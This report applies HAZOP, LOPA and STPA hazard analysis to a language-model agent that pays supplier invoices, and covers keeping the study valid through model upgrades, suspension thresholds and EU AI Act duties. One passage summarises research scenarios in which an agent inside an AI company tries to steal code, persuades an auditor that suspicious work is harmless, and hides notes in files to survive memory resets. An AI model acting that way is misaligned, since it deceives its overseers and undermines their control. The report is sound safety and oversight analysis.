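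At the payments company, one loss is money paid to a thief. The corresponding hazard is that the payment system contains a payment to an account that isn't the supplier's, and the constraint is that no such payment may leave the bank. The control structure includes the agent, which schedules payments; the clerks, who can cancel a payment during the overnight hold; the administrator, who sets the caps; and the finance director, who can shut the agent down.

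The four questions, applied to a clerk's decision to cancel a payment, might give these answers:

| Question | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not taken | The clerk lets a payment to a thief's account go through |
| Taken when unsafe | The clerk cancels a genuine payment, and a sole trader can't pay wages |
| Wrong time or order | The clerk cancels after the bank has released the money |
| Wrong length of time | The cancellation lasts only until the next payment run |

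The last row leads to a scenario that is easy to miss. On Monday night, the agent schedules a payment to a new account. On Tuesday morning, a clerk becomes suspicious of the account and cancels the payment. The payment system returns the invoice to the unpaid list without recording why. On Tuesday night, the agent finds the invoice there and schedules the payment again. On Wednesday, a different clerk, who doesn't know about the suspicion, lets the payment go through.

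The hold, the cancellation and the agent all work as designed. The loss happens because neither the agent nor the second clerk receives the reason for the cancellation. The remedy is to make the payment system block a cancelled invoice until a clerk releases it.

A HAZOP team might find the same scenario by applying the guide word "more" to the number of times the agent schedules a payment. STPA leads to it more directly because analysts examine the clerk's decisions in the same way as the agent's and consider how long each decision lasts.

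STPA takes about as much work as a small HAZOP. Four controllers with three control actions each, and four questions per action, would give $4 \times 3 \times 4 = 48$ questions, or about seven hours at nine minutes each. Tetteh and colleagues' software can generate this list, and it also requires a constraint for every unsafe action.

### The case that HAZOP misses losses where nothing failed

Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, calls HAZOP "very powerful" and notes that it considers deviations as well as failures. But Leveson argues that it and other traditional tools rest on an incomplete idea of what causes accidents. Computers rarely break the way a valve does. They do what their designers asked for, which can be unsafe in situations the designers hadn't considered. Operators now supervise automation more than they run equipment, and they make mistakes because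 they misunderstand what the automation is doing.

Leveson's main illustration is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with liquid ethylbenzene. The ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst, which everyone had believed impossible, and produced gas. An automatic system then closed the outlet to the flare, which burns off waste gas, because liquid must not enter it. This trapped the gas, pressure rose too fast for the relief devices, and the reactor exploded. The protective equipment had worked as designed, but closing the outlet had helped to cause the explosion.

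A good HAZOP team might have asked about "more pressure" and "no flow to the flare", since both are ordinary deviations. But a team that shared the false belief about the catalyst would have had trouble finding a credible cause for the gas. STPA analysts could also share that belief.

HAZOP's ability to find a loss in which nothing failed depends largely on the design intent. Guide words help a team find departures from the intent, but not mistakes in the intent itself. That is why the payments company's intent doesn't simply refer to "the account on file". STPA is less exposed to this problem because it starts from the loss. A HAZOP team can partly protect itself by writing the intent in terms of outcomes, such as payment to the supplier's own account, and by asking whether a loss could occur even if the agent fully met each intent.

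### The fertiliser plant

The main evidence for Leveson's position is a comparison that Jamal and colleagues published in 2022, which covers the part of a fertiliser plant that removes carbon dioxide from gas. Before the plant started, an experienced team carried out a HAZOP with some additional LOPA-style analysis, and independent reviewers looked for gaps. The HAZOP produced 436 actions but missed the need to shut off a seal gas supply valve whenever a reactor called the methanator trips. This omission contributed to a hydrogen fire after the plant opened.

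A second team then applied STPA to the same system. According to Leveson, its members knew nothing about the fire and could use only information from before the plant opened. The team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, had less than half the time and knew the plant less well. It identified the causes of the fire and the corrective actions.

The missed flaw is the type that Leveson's theory predicts, because it involves what one part of the automation should do when another part acts. Leveson also says the HAZOP inadequately treated conflicting commands from different controllers, missing feedback and untested assumptions about operators. All of these occur in the payments workflow.

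But the comparison covers only one plant, where HAZOP had already failed. Suppose that HAZOP and STPA each miss one hazard in five, independently of each other. If researchers choose an accident that a HAZOP missed, HAZOP scores zero and STPA still has an 80% chance of finding the hazard, even though the two methods are equally good. A fair comparison would also need accidents that an STPA had missed, or a sample of plants chosen before anybody knew what would go wrong.

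The second team might have found the missing shut-off partly because it had different people. Two teams can list very different hazards, as the groups at the hospital clinic did, so a second HAZOP with new people might also have found it. Leveson's account doesn't give the total number of STPA recommendations either, so readers can't tell how many were unhelpful.

Leveson originated STPA, so she has an interest in the outcome, and John Thomas, who wrote the STPA handbook with her, appears to have co-written the fertiliser plant comparison. She considers it the most scientific comparison available and criticises others for comparing HAZOP experts with STPA beginners. She also says that scientific comparisons in the process industry are only beginning. The fertiliser plant comparison is a good reason to try STPA alongside HAZOP, but too little evidence for replacing one with the other.

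### STPA on language-model agents

Doshi and colleagues use STPA to produce rules that software can enforce on an agent's tool calls. In their calendar example, meeting participants value timely information, so one loss is hearing about a change too late. From this loss they derive a requirement that the agent promptly notify everyone. They then turn the requirement into an exact rule that the agent must send one email to each participant immediately after each call to the tool that changes an event. Software can check this rule without interpreting the email's text.

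The payments company could do the same with the call-back. The loss is a payment to a thief, and the requirement is that the supplier confirm each change of bank details. The rule is that the supplier system does not save a new account unless its log contains a completed call-back for that request.

Doshi and colleagues tested their rules only in the formal model and had yet to build the program that would enforce them on a real agent. Their privacy rule also depends on labels that mark data as private, and the model can't check whether real data is labelled correctly. If a medical appointment is labelled "public", the rule will let it through. The researchers limit the approach to agents with a specific task because nobody can write precise requirements for an agent that might do anything.

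Mylius applied STPA to a hypothetical agent that runs experiments inside an AI company and might try to steal the company's code. The analysis covers one of 18 hazards and develops four unsafe control actions into scenarios. In one, the security team detects an attempted theft but delays shutting the agent down because the company wants to finish its research. In another, the agent persuades a human auditor that suspicious work is harmless. In a third, the agent hides notes in ordinary files to preserve them when the system resets its memory.

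The first scenario could easily happen in an accounts department. At month end, with hundreds of suppliers waiting to be paid, a manager may hesitate to stop an agent that has made one odd payment. The company should decide in advance who can stop the agent, and tell that person that nobody will blame them for a false alarm.

Mylius found causes that an earlier safety argument for the same imagined system had not made explicit. This is weak evidence for STPA, because the earlier argument was not meant to be exhaustive, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes. No AI company took part, and Mylius recommends a pilot on a real system. The closest thing to one is an earlier pilot at Google, which Mylius cites. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and fixing them early would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. However,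 that pilot studied the reliability of an online service, not an AI agent.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, also studied an imagined agent that writes code inside an AI company. They reconstructed the company's controls from public documents. Using a related method for early designs, they found that the documents named somebody who could expand the agent's deployment but nobody who could reduce it. The payments company might find the same gap in its own rules. After an outage, the administrator can raise the daily cap to clear the backlog, but the rules may not make anyone responsible for lowering it again.

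Carlucci and colleagues considered HAZOP but decided against it because it assumes well-defined nodes with a clear intent, rather than an adversary. This is a good reason for a coding agent, which may do something different every hour. It applies less to the payments agent, which has three nodes with written intents, and whose most expensive HAZOP row was about a thief. Carlucci and colleagues also expect different analysts to draw different control structures and find different hazards, so STPA probably shares the unreliability that Suokas measured in HAZOP.

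STPA can also produce more material than anyone can use. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o to help with an STPA of an app that recommends hiking trails. They listed 20 stakeholder groups, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Analysing the losses for hazards cost less than $2. They merged the hazards into 50 and designed controls for three of them. Some ideas were valuable, such as the possibility that the app recommends a trail during dangerous conditions, but a person still had to decide which ones mattered.

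### No published study of a live business agent

A search of research preprints found no HAZOP or LOPA of a language-model agent in a live business. Companies may have done such studies without publishing them. Until somebody publishes one, there is no public evidence of what share of an agent's hazards a HAZOP team would find, or whether the agent would cause fewer losses afterwards.

*From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) divides an agent and its surroundings into seven layers, such as data, decision logic and timing. Each layer can fail in five ways: corruption, delay, omission, replay or coupling abuse. A sequence of these failures forms a path to a loss, much as a HAZOP deviation leads to a consequence, and the framework aims to estimate the residual risk. There are 35 pairs of layer and failure, so a path with three steps could take more than 40,000 forms, including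 impossible ones, and an analyst who knew the workflow would have to choose which to examine.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) includes a general table of hazards and their severities, in which "incorrect decision-making" is rated low. One incorrect decision by the payments agent about a supplier's bank account could cost $600,000, so a company should set the severities itself, though it can use such a table to check for hazards it has missed.

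In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), interviewers asked developers of agent products to choose one risk and draw its causes, consequences and controls on a bow-tie diagram. The products were real, but an interview about one risk is narrower than a team's study of the whole process.

HAZOP could also test whether the people who approve an AI system understand it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes a 90-minute exercise in which a decision-maker, working without AI assistance, applies guide words such as "partial", "deferred" and "assumed" to find objections that the safety analysis missed. In a separate exercise, the decision-maker looks for two or three errors planted in a plausible analysis. The payments company could ask its finance director to do a short version before signing to accept the remaining risk.

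### Choosing between HAZOP and STPA

HAZOP is the better starting point for an agent with a few stable steps, especially if each step has a clear intent and a wrong action leads fairly directly to a loss. The payments agent is like this. Clerks can also learn the method quickly, because a question like "what if the request came from someone else?" is natural to ask about their own work.

STPA is the better starting point when several people and programs control the same thing, or when the agent decides for itself how to reach a broad goal. A coding agent with access to live systems has no fixed sequence of steps to divide into nodes, but a team can still ask who can stop it and what information they would have. STPA is also useful before anyone has designed the workflow in detail.

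The two methods work well together when a company has both kinds of problem. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) used both on a prototype robot that supports patients with limited upper-body strength during breast X-rays. The researchers looked for technical and procedural deviations with SHARD, a version of HAZOP for computer systems whose guide words are omission, commission, early, late and value. They used STPA to look for unsafe actions that arise when people interact with the robot. Many of the hazards came from bad timing, premature actions and misunderstandings of what the robot was doing, rather than from broken parts. Because the two methods had different jobs, the results can't show which is better.

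For the payments agent, a reasonable plan is to do a HAZOP of the three nodes and then spend a day on an STPA of the controls around them: the hold, the caps, the call-back and the stop command. The HAZOP will have added or changed several of these controls, and the decisions of clerks, administrators and software interact there. The second study should include some new people, since a fresh team is likely to find additional hazards whichever method it uses.

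STPA doesn't estimate frequencies, so the company still needs LOPA for scenarios such as the fraudulent change of bank details. But many of the scenarios STPA finds don't need a frequency estimate. If the payment system returns a cancelled invoice to the unpaid list, it will do so every time, so the company should correct the design instead of estimating how often a second clerk will notice.

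## Keeping the study valid when the model or the workflow changes

A hazard study describes a process as it was when the team met. The payments team studied one model with one set of instructions and permissions, handling about 160 invoices a day. If any of these changes, a row on the worksheet or a number in the LOPA may no longer be correct.

### How plants keep a study current

Plants keep a hazard study valid in two ways. Under management of change, somebody reviews each change for new hazards before it takes effect. Under revalidation, a team reviews the whole study again at fixed intervals, which OSHA's rule limits to five years.

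Leveson observes that accidents usually follow a change in the system or its surroundings, and that companies too often skip their management-of-change procedures or apply them loosely. Some changes also happen so gradually that nobody thinks to review them.

*HAZOP Revalidation and Focus on Major Accident Hazards* (Kenny, 2019) describes an alarm at ExxonMobil's Fawley site in England that warned operators when the liquid in a tower rose too high. An earlier assessment had relied on the alarm and rated the risk of overfilling as low. Then problems with the steam supply began shutting the unit down two or three times a year, and the level could climb during each restart. The worst such alarm went off 14 times after the assessment. Its sensor was also so low on the tower that operators might get used to the alarm, and the site had cut its testing from several times a year to once every three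 or four years.

In 2018, a team examined these records and found that the extra restarts had made the scenario about ten times as frequent as the assessment assumed. The team also decided not to count an operator's response to the alarm as a safeguard during a restart. The unit had eight similar towers, so eight risks rose to medium. Kenny reports that formal reviews of changes revealed few new risks at the site, and that most new risks came from gradual changes like these.

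The Fawley team was using a *delta HAZOP*, which studies only what has changed since the last full one. It halves the meeting time but needs more preparation, because somebody has to collect the operating records first. It also can't reveal anything the earlier team missed. Kenny therefore limits it to units that have had at least two full HAZOPs, with nearly all the findings resolved and every modification put through management of change. The payments company has done only one HAZOP, so its next should be a full one. Five years would be too long to wait, since the supplier may replace the model several times before then. A year is more reasonable, with a review of each change in between.

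### What counts as a change

For an agent, at least six kinds of change should reopen part of the study:

| Change | Deviations | Worst credible error | Error rate | Safeguard credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Unrequested actions and false reports | Only if the agent can now reach more | Measure again | AI checkers and human reviewers |
| Edited prompt | Rows about the edited instruction | No change | Measure again | AI checkers that use the same text |
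| New tool or permission | The whole node, and the path across nodes | Rate again | Measure for tasks that use the tool | Every safeguard the tool could reach |
| New document source | Data read and source of the instruction | Only if it brings larger invoices | Measure for those documents | Checks that the company tested only on old documents |
| Higher volume | Timing and repetitions | Rate again | Recalculate errors per year | Caps, holds and reviewers |
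| Faster approvals | None | No change | No change | The approval itself |

Even an edit that only tidies the prompt belongs in the table, because rewording alone made many agents worse in Rabanser and colleagues' tests.

Higher volume can increase the worst credible error if it leads someone to raise the caps. Suppose the company buys a competitor and its invoices double. As a routine adjustment, the administrator raises the agent's daily cap from $350,000 to $700,000 so that suppliers get paid on time. The agent could now misdirect more than $500,000 in a day. The company tolerates an error that large only once in 100 years, instead of once in 10, so the protection must be ten times stronger.

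The last change in the table happens without anyone deciding to make it. If the clerk spent 30 seconds on each approval in January and spends eight in June, only the log will show the difference.

The supplier may also change the model without telling the company. In Yang's tests, nearly half of the batches were answered by a different version of Claude Opus than the one requested. The company should ask for a fixed version and for notice before the supplier withdraws it. The company's software should also check that the version listed in each reply matches the one the company tested.

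Small changes that are harmless individually can be dangerous together. Kenny cites a tank explosion that killed one person and injured 36. Several small changes to the tank's design and operation had together raised the inlet temperature until a reaction started. So whoever reviews the fifth edit to the agent's prompt should compare the new prompt with the version the team studied, as well as with the fourth edit.

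### Moving to a better model

Suppose the payments agent moves to a new model that makes half as many invoice errors and accepts 2% of false requests to change bank details, down from 5%. The company has three safeguards against this fraud: an AI checker that reads the request, the clerk's call-back, and the bank's name check. The name check sometimes delays genuine payments to suppliers that trade under another name, so the finance director proposes dropping it now that the agent is better.

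In the earlier test of 1,000 false requests, the old model accepted 50, and the checker missed 25 of those. Suppose 20 of the 50 came from stolen mailboxes and their text showed no sign that they were false, while the other 30 were cruder forgeries. The checker missed all 20 requests from stolen mailboxes and five of the cruder forgeries. The new model refuses all 30 cruder forgeries but still accepts the 20 requests from stolen mailboxes, so the checker misses every false request that the new model accepts.

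With six false requests a year and a call-back that fails one time in ten, the fraud calculation without the name check becomes:

| Figures used | Calculation | Thefts a year | Target of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 6 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.015 | Missed |
| New model, with the checker's old miss rate | 6 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.006 | Met |
| New model, with the checker measured again | 6 × 0.02 × 1 × 0.1 | 0.012 | Missed |

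The checker hasn't changed, but its miss rate has risen because the new model mainly removed errors that the checker was good at catching. The agent accepts 60% fewer false requests, but the number that get past both the agent and the checker falls by only 20%. An analyst who updated only the agent's error rate would overlook this and approve the director's proposal. If the company keeps the name check, it can expect 0.0012 thefts a year, which is well within the target.

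Real upgrades could have this effect, since Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers. But they compared models on fixed sets of questions and didn't follow a working agent through an upgrade, so the company can't tell from their results how large the effect will be on its own invoices.

The average also doesn't show how large the errors are. Twenty errors a year at $2,500 each cost $50,000, while ten at $8,000 each cost $80,000. A clerk who approves payments will also see wrong ones half as often, and people tend to get worse at spotting errors when they see fewer of them.

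The company should repeat these tests before the new model goes live:

- **False requests.** The team measures the acceptance rate again, then tests the checker on requests that fooled the new model. To find 30 of these at a 2% acceptance rate, it needs about 1,500 requests instead of 600.
- **Ordinary invoices.** Both models process the same invoices for a month, but only the old one can schedule payments. If they disagree on 2% of about 3,300 invoices, a clerk has 67 to examine. This won't reveal errors that both models make.
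- **Planted errors.** These go through the whole system, because a new model may format its output differently and a fixed rule may no longer recognise it.
- **The worksheet.** The team asks again about "as well as", "other than" and the agent's reports, since a more capable model may take on extra work.
- **Caps and permissions.** One forbidden attempt at each is enough, since these don't depend on the model.

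Live results would accumulate too slowly to replace the tests. At 20 errors a year, the old model would make two or fewer in about one quarter out of eight, so a count that low in the new model's first quarter is weak evidence of improvement.

The company can remove a safeguard if the scenario would still meet its limit without that safeguard, based on miss rates measured on the new model's errors. It should wait some time after the upgrade to do this, because if it makes both changes at once and losses rise, it will have trouble telling which change was responsible.

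### Records worth keeping

Chambers recommends replacing one-time assessments with event-triggered reviews throughout an AI system's life, but also warns that both periodic and triggered reviews can miss risks that change over time. For example, if suppliers gradually adopt new invoice layouts, no single event triggers a review of the study.

Operating records can reveal such changes if the company chooses the right ones. Leveson proposes indicators that track the assumptions behind the hazard analysis. She notes that process companies commonly count leaks as an early warning, but that leaks would not have revealed the growing risk before the major accidents of recent decades. In the payments company, the number of false requests would be a more useful indicator than the number of $20 overpayments, because the fraud calculation assumes six false requests a year. A fall in overpayments would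 reveal nothing about thieves with stolen mailboxes.

Kenny's list of records for a delta HAZOP includes several that an accounts department could keep:

- **Demands on each safeguard:** how often the cap, the call-back or the name check had to stop something.
- **Bypasses:** skipped call-backs, urgent payments that avoided the overnight hold, changes that nobody reviewed, and temporary changes that have stayed in place too long.
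- **Tests:** those that are overdue, and those that a safeguard failed.
- **Near misses:** what happened, and how many safeguards were left.
- **Open actions:** recommendations from the study that nobody has completed.

Kenny also asks about staffing. The payments company should record how many clerks can still do the agent's work, since it will need them if it has to switch the agent off.

### When to suspend the agent's authority

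The company should decide in advance which results will lead it to suspend the agent's authority, for the same reason that it sets tolerable frequencies before seeing any estimates.

These illustrative thresholds apply to the authority to change bank details. They use the original fraud calculation, in which the agent accepts 5% of false requests and the call-back and the name check each fail 10% of the time.

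| Signal | What the study assumed | Suspend the authority after |
|---|---|---|
| False requests received | 6 a year | 5 in a quarter |
| False changes stopped only by the bank's name check | 1 in 33 years | 1 |
| Skipped call-backs | Fewer than 1 in 10 | 3 in a month |
| Tests of the call-back or name check | On schedule | One full interval overdue |
| Model version | The version tested | Any reply from another version |
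| Actions from the study on this scenario | Completed on time | 30 days overdue |

The first threshold comes from the LOPA, whose target allows at most 20 false requests a year, or five a quarter. If the true rate were still six a year, five or more would arrive in a quarter less than 2% of the time. The second threshold is so strict because the study's estimate was only $6 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.03$ such events a year. A single event could still be bad luck, but a wrong assumption is more likely.

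About 25 requests arrive each month, so three skipped calls are 12% of them, and the call-back fails more than one time in ten even if every completed call works. If an overdue test means the company can no longer justify the credit for one of the two layers, the estimate rises to 0.03 thefts a year, three times the limit.

Suspending this authority would take up only about six hours of clerks' time a month, so the company can tolerate some false alarms. Clerks would need about 110 hours a month to replace the agent in scheduling payments, and people will ignore a threshold if acting on it takes more time than they have. For scheduling, the company could first lower the cap on each payment and stop the agent completely only for something serious, such as a duplicated run.

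Software outside the agent should remove the permission when a count reaches its threshold, and someone outside the project should decide when to restore it. But the counts include only what the company notices, so a theft that gets past every safeguard isn't counted until the supplier complains.

### What EU law requires

European Union law will require some of this upkeep, but only for AI systems that the AI Act classifies as high-risk. Most internal payment or support agents fall outside that class. A system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one, or if its intended use is on a list. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex III* reproduces the list, which includes screening job applicants, monitoring workers' performance, judging people's creditworthiness and prioritising emergency calls. It has no entry for paying suppliers or answering ordinary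 customer questions. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the list as exhaustive.

A change to the workflow can move an agent into the class. If the company let its agent decide which individual customers may pay by instalments, the agent could be judging their creditworthiness. If the company used an AI system to rate how carefully each clerk approves payments, that system could count as monitoring workers. According to the draft guidelines, adding human approval doesn't take a listed use out of the class, and linked agents that together serve such a use count as one system. Any change review should therefore include a question about the agent's purpose.

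The European Commission's *Article 9* requires continuous risk management throughout a high-risk system's life, with regular review. The provider, broadly the organisation that puts the system on the market or into service, must identify foreseeable risks, including those from misuse, and evaluate new ones that appear in monitoring data. It must first try to remove or reduce risks through design, and it must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set beforehand. A hazard study with suspension thresholds would supply much of this. However, the article concerns health, safety and fundamental rights, so the $600,000 theft would matter little under it, while the disclosure of a sole trader's home address could matter a lot.

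The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing an AI system be able to understand its limits, override its output, and stop it in a safe state. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias. Awareness alone is unlikely to be enough, since even trained professionals tend to miss rare errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers neglects how design and context cause the bias. A clerk who must approve a payment every 30 seconds would have this bias however good the provider's documentation was.

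These duties do not apply until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amendments in force since 27 July 2026. They were delayed partly because technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports only one published so far. Another duty already applies, including to ordinary agents. Companies that use AI must take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

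Upgrades will also have legal consequences. A high-risk system already in service when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, and replacing the model could well be such a change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, a company that modifies a high-risk system it bought may take on the provider's duties. A company with a high-risk agent should therefore ask a lawyer about each planned upgrade and record the answer with the rest of the change review.
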